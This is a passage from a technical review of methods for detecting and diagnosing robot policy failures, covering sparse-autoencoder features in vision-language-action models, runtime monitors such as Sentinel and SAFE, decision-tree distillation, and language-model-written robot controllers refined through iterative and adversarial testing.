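The notes usually matched the record but often gave the wrong type of failure. On OpenVLA, 85 to 89 percent of the language model's answers agreed with the record, but its failure category matched the simulator's label for only 15 of 48 failures (Wilson interval 20 to 45 percent). A simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the record contains too few concepts to separate the types. The simulator's labels describe physical stages of the task, so even a perfect score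 would not show whether MIND can distinguish an early closure from a misjudged position.

### How well the named features detect failures

The team compared MIND's monitor with one that reads the full activations. The table gives the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The brackets show the share of successful runs that raised a false alarm.

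| Policy and tasks | Full activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| Real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
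| Real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

The main result is that restricting the monitor to named features reduces its accuracy little, if at all. The difference between 0.991 and 0.988 could easily be due to chance. The π0.5 test had 88 successful runs, so the halved false-alarm rate amounts to false alarms in about three runs instead of five. The monitor did raise the alarm sooner with named features, at a median of 10 steps after failure onset compared with 25. However, the 0.991 comes from a tree-based score instead of a weighted sum, so the exact split into contributions doesn't apply to it.

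Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, so a monitor could flag them by length alone, without detecting anything wrong. To check for this, the team tested a rule that raises an alarm once a run outlasts 95 percent of the successful ones. On OpenVLA and π0.5, the rule reacted 49 to 158 steps after the onset, while the named features took 10 to 28. For LingBot-VLA, which controls two arms, the team scored only the opening frames to remove the effect of length. Of the 91 failures to lift the pot, 58 happened after both arms had grasped it, too late for either monitor to detect.

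The physical robot ran π0.5 and failed 11 of 19 attempts with the pot and lid and 14 of 22 with the cups. The 95 percent interval for the named features on the pot task runs from 0.44 to 0.95, so they may do no better than guessing. The operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little of each failure to detect. The best of several variants reached 0.84 on the pot and 0.70 on the cups, but the best variant was different for each task, so these figures are probably optimistic.

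### Monitors that raise an alarm without a diagnosis

A *runtime monitor* can be useful even if it doesn't explain a failure, because its alarm lets the robot stop or ask for help. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, a monitor for diffusion policies that combines two detectors running in parallel.

One detector checks whether the policy keeps changing its plan. Suppose a policy plans 16 movements, executes 8 and then plans 16 more. The last 8 movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. A policy may have several good routes, so the detector samples many plans each time and measures how far the old set is from the new one over those 8 shared moments. It adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs.

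A robot can have consistent plans and still steadily do the wrong thing, so Sentinel also sends the video so far and a task description to a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o, the model used in most of the tests, took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia and colleagues consider this delay acceptable because a stalled robot is less urgent than an erratic one.

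The consistency detector was 96 percent accurate on a simulated box-closing task where most failures were erratic. Under conditions that mainly caused lack of progress, it caught only 44 percent of failures, while the two detectors together caught 93 percent. In 20 real trials of pushing a chair, the combination caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm.

The team set the chair threshold from only ten successful runs, which is too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If a new successful run resembles those ten, its total has a 1 in 11 chance of being the highest of the eleven. Even a threshold at the highest of the ten totals would therefore give a false alarm in about 1 in 11 successful runs.

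*SAFE* (2025) reads the policy's activations, as MIND does, but feeds them directly to a small network that outputs one failure score. The network learns from whole runs labelled as successes or failures. The threshold for failure at each moment is the average score of successful runs at that moment, plus a margin wide enough that a chosen share of similar successful runs would never cross the threshold.

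This design is meant to detect failures on tasks the detector has never seen. Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, SAFE's simplest version had an AUROC of 0.78 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Sentinel's consistency score averaged 0.65 on the three combinations where it could run, but this test used 10 sampled plans per step instead of the 256 that Agia and colleagues used. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step. SAFE's guarantee about false alarms is based on successful runs of familiar tasks and may not hold on new ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on SAFE to handle such changes in conditions, and *FailureSpot* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold to find when in a run the failure begins.

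| Monitor | What it watches | How the threshold is set | What the alarm reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, consistency | Changes between successive plans | 95th percentile of successful runs | Erratic behaviour |
| Sentinel, video | Camera images and the task description | None: the model answers "ok" or "failure" | Lack of progress |
| SAFE | Activations of the last layer | Time-varying limit from successful runs | A score |
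| MIND | Named features, mostly from middle layers | 5% false alarms on successful training runs | A ranked list of concepts |

Ahmed and colleagues did not test MIND against Sentinel or SAFE, and the published scores aren't comparable because SAFE's 0.78 is for new tasks, while MIND's 0.991 is for familiar tasks with the objects moved. Agia acknowledges in his dissertation, which covers both CUPID and Sentinel, that although monitoring can prevent unsafe outcomes, it doesn't explain why a policy behaves as it does.

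### Are most features memorised?

A feature is useful for diagnosis only if it keeps its meaning in new situations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) could interpret 95 of 120 randomly chosen features, but they found that most features responded to particular training episodes or scenes and did not generalise. The table covers OpenVLA and the part of π0.5 that processes images and words. LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and DROID contains recordings of real robots in many places.

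| Policy | Training data | Features | General features |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 (2.6%) |
| π0.5 | DROID | 6,649 | 719 (10.8%) |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO, Goal tasks | 9,389 | 42 (0.4%) |

Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand for LIBERO and DROID and fitted a classifier to each set of labels. For LIBERO, the estimated probability that a feature is general is

σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

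where σ converts the sum to a probability, o is how many times the feature switches on per episode in which it is active, c is the share of episodes in which it is active, a is its average peak strength and r is the average share of an episode that each activation lasts.

This formula undercounts general features, as Swann and colleagues acknowledge. One feature responds to the robot's starting pose, whatever the scene or task. It fires once per episode in 73 percent of episodes, but the formula gives it a probability of only 27 percent, so the classifier labels it memorised. Even if it fired in every episode, its probability would be only 37 percent.

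Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorised features depends on how Swann's team built and named its features. Swann's main autoencoder takes as input the average of all the tokens at each moment, and most of the tokens are image patches. A signal of 8 in one of 800 tokens adds only 0.01 to that average. MIND's autoencoder processes each token separately, and MIND keeps a feature's name only if the name still fits in new episodes. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) also trains its autoencoder on one list of activations per moment, so the objection may apply there too.

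The objection is plausible, but the evidence doesn't settle it. Swann and colleagues also tried keeping the words separate while averaging each camera's patches. They found the results less interpretable, with fewer than ten general features per layer, and suspected they needed more data. MIND differs from their main method in several other ways, including a dictionary with four times as many features for each activation and a different test of generality. Ahmed and colleagues did not apply their naming rule to averaged tokens, a test that would have isolated the effect of averaging.

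The two results are also more compatible than the dispute suggests, because MIND shows only that a useful minority of features generalises. In an OpenVLA autoencoder, at most 59 of the 16,384 features (under 0.4 percent) kept their names at new starting positions. The others aren't necessarily memorised, because they may follow something not on the list of concepts. The generalising minority was larger on π0.5, where the monitor used 4,425 named features for 31 concepts.

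Memorised features could still help with diagnosis. Swann and colleagues suggest a monitor that warns when a policy is relying on a memorised sequence of movements. They also found more general features in policies trained on more varied data, so developers may be able to compare training methods without running the robot.

### Cause or accompaniment

Forcing a feature on shows what effects it can have, but not whether it had them in a particular failure. MIND forces features to values higher than any recorded while fitting them, so a feature that moves the arm under these conditions might have little effect at its normal strength. MIND forces only features for actions, so whether the policy uses the "gripper near the bowl" feature when it commands the gripper to close remains untested.

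Swann and colleagues' results show that even a clear name isn't a reliable guide to what a feature does when it is forced on. Forcing on a feature for lining up with an object made the robot hover above the object without picking it up, as one would expect from its name. But many other features with equally clear meanings had little or unpredictable effect.

An alarm may also come too late to show what caused a failure. In an example from *SAFE*, the activations of a failing run look normal until the robot drops a pot, and only then resemble those of other failures, so the change can't have caused the drop. In the OpenVLA bowl run, the alarm came 32 steps after the onset, so some of the five decisions to close the gripper may have been attempts to recover from an earlier miss. The ranked list of features describes the run at the moment of the alarm, but a diagnosis should focus on the steps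 before the onset.

*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sorts features by whether they are more strongly associated with successful runs or with failures it attributes to "state hallucination". This sorting can suggest which features to test, but it would also pick out features that respond to a failure already under way.

A direct test would repeat the failed run from the same starting position while suppressing the suspected feature, meaning holding it at zero. For the bowl, the engineer would suppress "gripper closing next" until the gripper reached the bowl, then let the policy continue normally. If the robot then grasped the bowl, and suppressing other features of similar strength didn't help, the feature would be part of the cause. Ahmed and colleagues did not run this test. On π0.5, forcing a named feature had the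 opposite of the expected effect, so suppressing it might make the gripper close sooner.

If the test succeeded, the engineer would still need to find out what turned the feature on. It could have been a reflection in the camera image, or demonstrations in which people closed the gripper too early.

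## Returning control to readable code written by language models

MIND attaches names to a network's features after training. An engineer can instead go back to controlling the robot with a program, which has named steps and explicit conditions from the start. Engineers once had to write that program by hand or extract it from a trained network. Language models can now write it and rewrite it when the robot fails.

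### Distilling a network into a tree

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained decision trees to imitate neural networks. Their algorithm, VIPER, lets the current tree control the system and records what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches. It adds these examples to its data, fits a new tree and repeats the process. At the end, it keeps the best tree.

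When fitting a tree, VIPER gives each state s the weight

V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if the system takes action a and the network decides from then on, and V(s) is the expected reward if the network decides throughout. Suppose that a collision costs the delivery cart 100 points and an unnecessary stop costs 1. A state in which driving on causes a collision has a weight of 100, and a state in an empty corridor has a weight of 1. The tree therefore learns the dangerous states first and stays smaller. For the video game Pong, a tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score, while a tree trained without the weights needed 7,967.

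A 31-node decision tree played a simplified Pong perfectly in tests, but a solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and misses it. Bastani and colleagues added a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in that case, then proved that the new controller never loses. Each proof took less than 5 seconds. The original network did not have this fault but may have others, so the proof is useful only if the system runs the tree instead.

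The trees become much larger for harder tasks. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly lower than the network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that smaller trees can perform as well as VIPER's, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extended the method to several agents. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a deep tree always gives the rules behind a decision, but there are too many for people to work through.

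### Rewriting the controller after each attempt

In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), a language model writes the controller as a Python program, with no trained network to imitate. The program then runs without the model. After each attempt, the model receives the program, some camera images and a log. The log includes the phases the robot went through, such as "reach" and "grasp", and the closest distance between the gripper and the object. Before writing a new controller, the model must state what mainly went wrong, whether the cause was in the vision code, the control logic or a parameter, and which single change would help most.

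If the new code does not compile, the system keeps the old controller. It also limits the size of every movement and commands no movement at any step where the code raises an error.

Kumar tested the method on a simulated robot arm with one camera that measures colour and depth. The model was a version of Claude Sonnet 4, run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Task | Calls to the model | Success of the final controller |
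|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 3 | 4 of 4 repeats |
| Put a can in a bin | 2 | 20 of 20 repeats |
| Stack a red cube on a green one | 20 | 91% |

Lifting succeeded in all four repeats, but so few repeats are compatible with a true success rate as low as 51 percent. In the can task, the model fixed two errors in how its code located the can. The first controller searched for a silver can, but the can looks red in the camera image. The second averaged the positions of all the red pixels, including a marker on the bin, so the arm moved towards the bin. The third used only the largest red region.

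### The stacking error

Stacking requires positions accurate to within about 2 centimetres, but the first controllers' position estimates were off by 5 to 8 centimetres, and they never succeeded. Several rewrites made the arm settle faster but did not reduce this error. The model inferred that the error was too large and too consistent to come from a badly chosen parameter, and examined the code that converts pixels to positions.

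That code calculates how far a point lies above or below the centre of the camera's view:

y = (v − c) × d / f

Here v is the pixel's row, c the central row, d the depth, and f the focal length in pixels. Suppose, for example, that f is 300 and the cube is 0.9 metres away and 10 rows from the centre. Then y is 10 × 0.9 / 300 = 0.03 metres. The faulty code had the opposite sign, because some graphics software counts rows from the bottom and some from the top. It would put the cube at −0.03 metres, an error of 6 centimetres. For a cube at the same depth but 5 rows from the centre, the error would be 3 centimetres, so no constant offset could correct both.

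The model also found that a simulator function for the camera's position and orientation assumed the other convention. After it corrected both faults, the error fell to 1.4 centimetres for the red cube and 1.9 for the green one.

| Version | Main change | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Adjustments to the movements | 0% |
| 7–8 | Sign corrected | 33% |
| 9 | Camera orientation corrected | 45% |
| 10 | Vision calibrated | 70% |
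| 11–16 | Smoother retreat and descent | about 75% |
| 17 | Retry after a failed grasp | 6 of 10 |
| 18 | Variable approach, with a bug | 76% |
| 19 | Separate correction for each cube | 83% |
| 20 | Green cube's position fixed before placing | 91% |

Kumar's table gives a trial count only for version 17. The Wilson interval for 6 out of 10 is 31 to 83 percent, so the apparent drop may be chance. In all the remaining failures of version 20, the gripper's fingers touched and moved the green cube. The model correctly identified this cause but did not find a way to avoid it.

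Kumar argues that the model could trace the error to a line because it could read the code. However, the model had received only the task, the simulator and the camera feed, so it had probably written the wrong formula itself. A policy that converts images directly into movements contains no such formula. Success also depends on the model, since OpenAI's Codex, running GPT 5.3, solved none of the three tasks within the same number of attempts.

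### Reading the code to choose the next test

Kumar's loop repairs only the failures it encounters. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second agent to look for more failures. In its method, RALLY, an agent called Bob writes and repairs the program. The second agent, Alice, reads Bob's code and logs and proposes changes to the scene that keep the task the same, such as hiding an object or moving the target during the run. After up to eight cycles, the program runs without further changes or calls to the language model that wrote it.

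Alice's score for a scene is

(1 − s₀) × max(0, s₁ − s₀)

where s₀ is Bob's success rate before the repair and s₁ is the rate two cycles later. A scene that Bob always fails and later always solves scores 1, while an impossible scene scores 0. By contrast, the adversary that attacked ANYmal earned its reward for causing failures, whether or not anyone could fix them.

Bob's new program replaces the old one only if it outperforms the old one on the new scene, succeeds there in at least four of five runs, and does no worse on the original and earlier scenes it is checked on.

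### From a failed movement to a branch

Yoo and colleagues also designed a version of Bob, RALLY-Bob, that divides each program into named actions with conditions for completing them. The program for putting a bowl on a plate has three such actions.

| Action | Complete when |
|---|---|
| acquire_bowl | The gripper holds the bowl above its support |
| transport_bowl | The bowl is above the plate at carrying height |
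| place_bowl | The bowl is on the plate, the gripper is open and the arm is clear |

Each action starts only if the previous one has finished. Within an action, if-else statements determine the response to the situation, and the log records the robot's measurements and decisions.

In one test, Alice moved the plate 10 centimetres while the robot approached the bowl. The robot grasped the bowl and found the plate's new position, but stopped before reaching it. In simplified form, the transport code was:

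```
for height in (normal, 4 cm lower, 8 cm lower):
    if move_above_plate(height, same_wrist_angle):
        return success
return failure
```

The log showed three failed searches for joint angles that would reach the required position, one for each height. This ruled out the grasp and the estimate of the plate's position as causes, and suggested the problem was a loop that varied the height but never the wrist angle. Bob added a search over wrist angles, and a tilt of 15 degrees worked. Success with the moving plate rose from 0 of 5 runs to 5 of 5.

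Unlike a network's code, this program branches, so a log can connect a failure to the code that ran. The explanation can still be incomplete. In another task, Alice blamed a failed grasp on a rule that ignored small movements of a book. Bob found a further cause: the book moved late in the descent, hit an open finger and tipped over before the program checked its position again.

### How much reading the code helps

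Yoo and colleagues tested RALLY-Bob and three existing systems, all using Claude Sonnet 5.5, on altered versions of 40 LIBERO tasks that neither agent had seen.

| System | Bob alone | With Alice |
|---|---|---|
| ASPIRE | 60.7% | 80.6% |
| RHO | 47.6% | 62.6% |
| GaP | 47.0% | 60.7% |
| RALLY-Bob | 65.5% | 83.2% |

On 12 of the tasks, Alice raised success by 14.8 percentage points with full access, but by only 2.5 points when it saw records of the runs without the code. Random scenes lowered success by 0.3 points. This is the strongest evidence here that readable code helps with debugging, although the reader was a language model and not a person.

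The evidence for named actions is weaker. Alice improved ASPIRE, which writes code without a fixed structure, by 19.9 points and RALLY-Bob by 17.7.

The improvements also carried over to a real robot arm that ran programs refined only in simulation. The arm's successes at putting a can in a box rose from 8 to 20 out of 20 trials. They rose from 0 to 14 when something hid the can from the main camera, and from 0 to 20 when the box moved.

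### Comparison with end-to-end policies

In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a coding agent with three vision-language-action models on 30 LIBERO tasks, with either the objects' positions swapped or the instruction changed to name a different object. The table averages the results over three sets of tasks.

| Controller | Swapped positions | Changed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0% |
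| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 25% | 1% |
| Coding agent | 20% | 16% |

The coding agent was much better at following new instructions, but π0.5 did slightly better with swapped positions. Neither was reliable.

Yoo and colleagues report larger advantages for code, using published results for the learned policies.

| Benchmark | Best learned policy | RALLY-Bob alone | RALLY-Bob with Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
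| LIBERO-Pro, original changes | 53.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 69.6% | 77.2% | 90.5% |
| LIBERO-MAX, changes during the run | 66.9% | 57.1% | 77.8% |

The training and test procedures differed, and each task had its own program, whereas a learned policy usually covers many tasks. The averages also don't show that each method did better on a different kind of change. On LIBERO-Pro, π0.5 succeeded in 96 percent of runs with altered objects but only 21 percent with moved objects, while RALLY-Bob with Alice succeeded in 80 percent of both.

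In another comparison on LIBERO-Pro, RALLY-Bob reached 98.3 percent and π0.5 reached 10.8 percent. But Bob had refined its programs on the same altered tasks, so this result doesn't show how well the programs handle unfamiliar changes.

### Learned parts inside readable programs

A readable program can still depend on neural networks to find objects, and reading the program doesn't reveal when those networks will be wrong. Fu and colleagues' agent, for example, calls SAM 3, which outlines objects that match a phrase, and Molmo 2, which points to them.

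In one of Yoo and colleagues' tests, a book blocked the view of a box of chocolate pudding, and the program picked up a blue can instead. Bob added a check that makes the robot look again with its wrist camera if the top of the detected object is more than 6 centimetres high. The check catches the can, but it would miss a wrong object as low as the pudding. RALLY does not repair the detectors, and Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that unnoticed detector errors can mislead Alice. Kumar's colour rules are readable throughout, but they suit objects with known, distinctive colours.

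The same difficulty applies to proofs. VIPER's proof for simplified Pong worked because the program received exact positions and the team had a model of the game. A proof about a program that calls a detector would need assumptions about the detector's errors, as with TaxiNet. Kumar and Yoo's team relied on test runs instead. Each of Bob's repairs is accepted or rejected based on five runs in a single layout, which are weak evidence about other layouts.

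### Long programs and difficult skills

Generated programs can also become hard to follow. One of RALLY-Bob's programs had at least 771 lines by its eleventh cycle. Repairs add thresholds such as the 6-centimetre limit. As with the cart's braking limit, a reader can't judge these from the code alone.

How well language models write control code also depends on the functions people give them. Fu and colleagues tested 12 models, which succeeded less often as the researchers replaced high-level functions with basic ones. Programs written by seven of the researchers succeeded in 88.5 percent of runs on average, and no model matched this in a single attempt. An agent that could revise its code, reuse functions and combine several proposed solutions did about as well as the human programs, or better, on four of seven tasks.

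Fu and colleagues found that adding camera images to the feedback lowered success compared with text logs alone, while written descriptions of what had changed raised it. Newer models may use images better than the ones they tested. Kumar did not test images and logs separately, so it is unclear how much the images helped with the stacking error.

Some skills are easier to demonstrate than to write down, and Kumar acknowledges that learned policies do better when demonstrations are available. A robot can also combine the two approaches. Yoo and colleagues cite results on ten simulated tasks, including folding clothes, in which GPT-6 Astra completed 26 percent of 50 runs when it controlled the robot alone and 48 percent when it could also use the learned policy π0.5. The high-level decisions may then be readable, but the learned movements remain just as hard to inspect.
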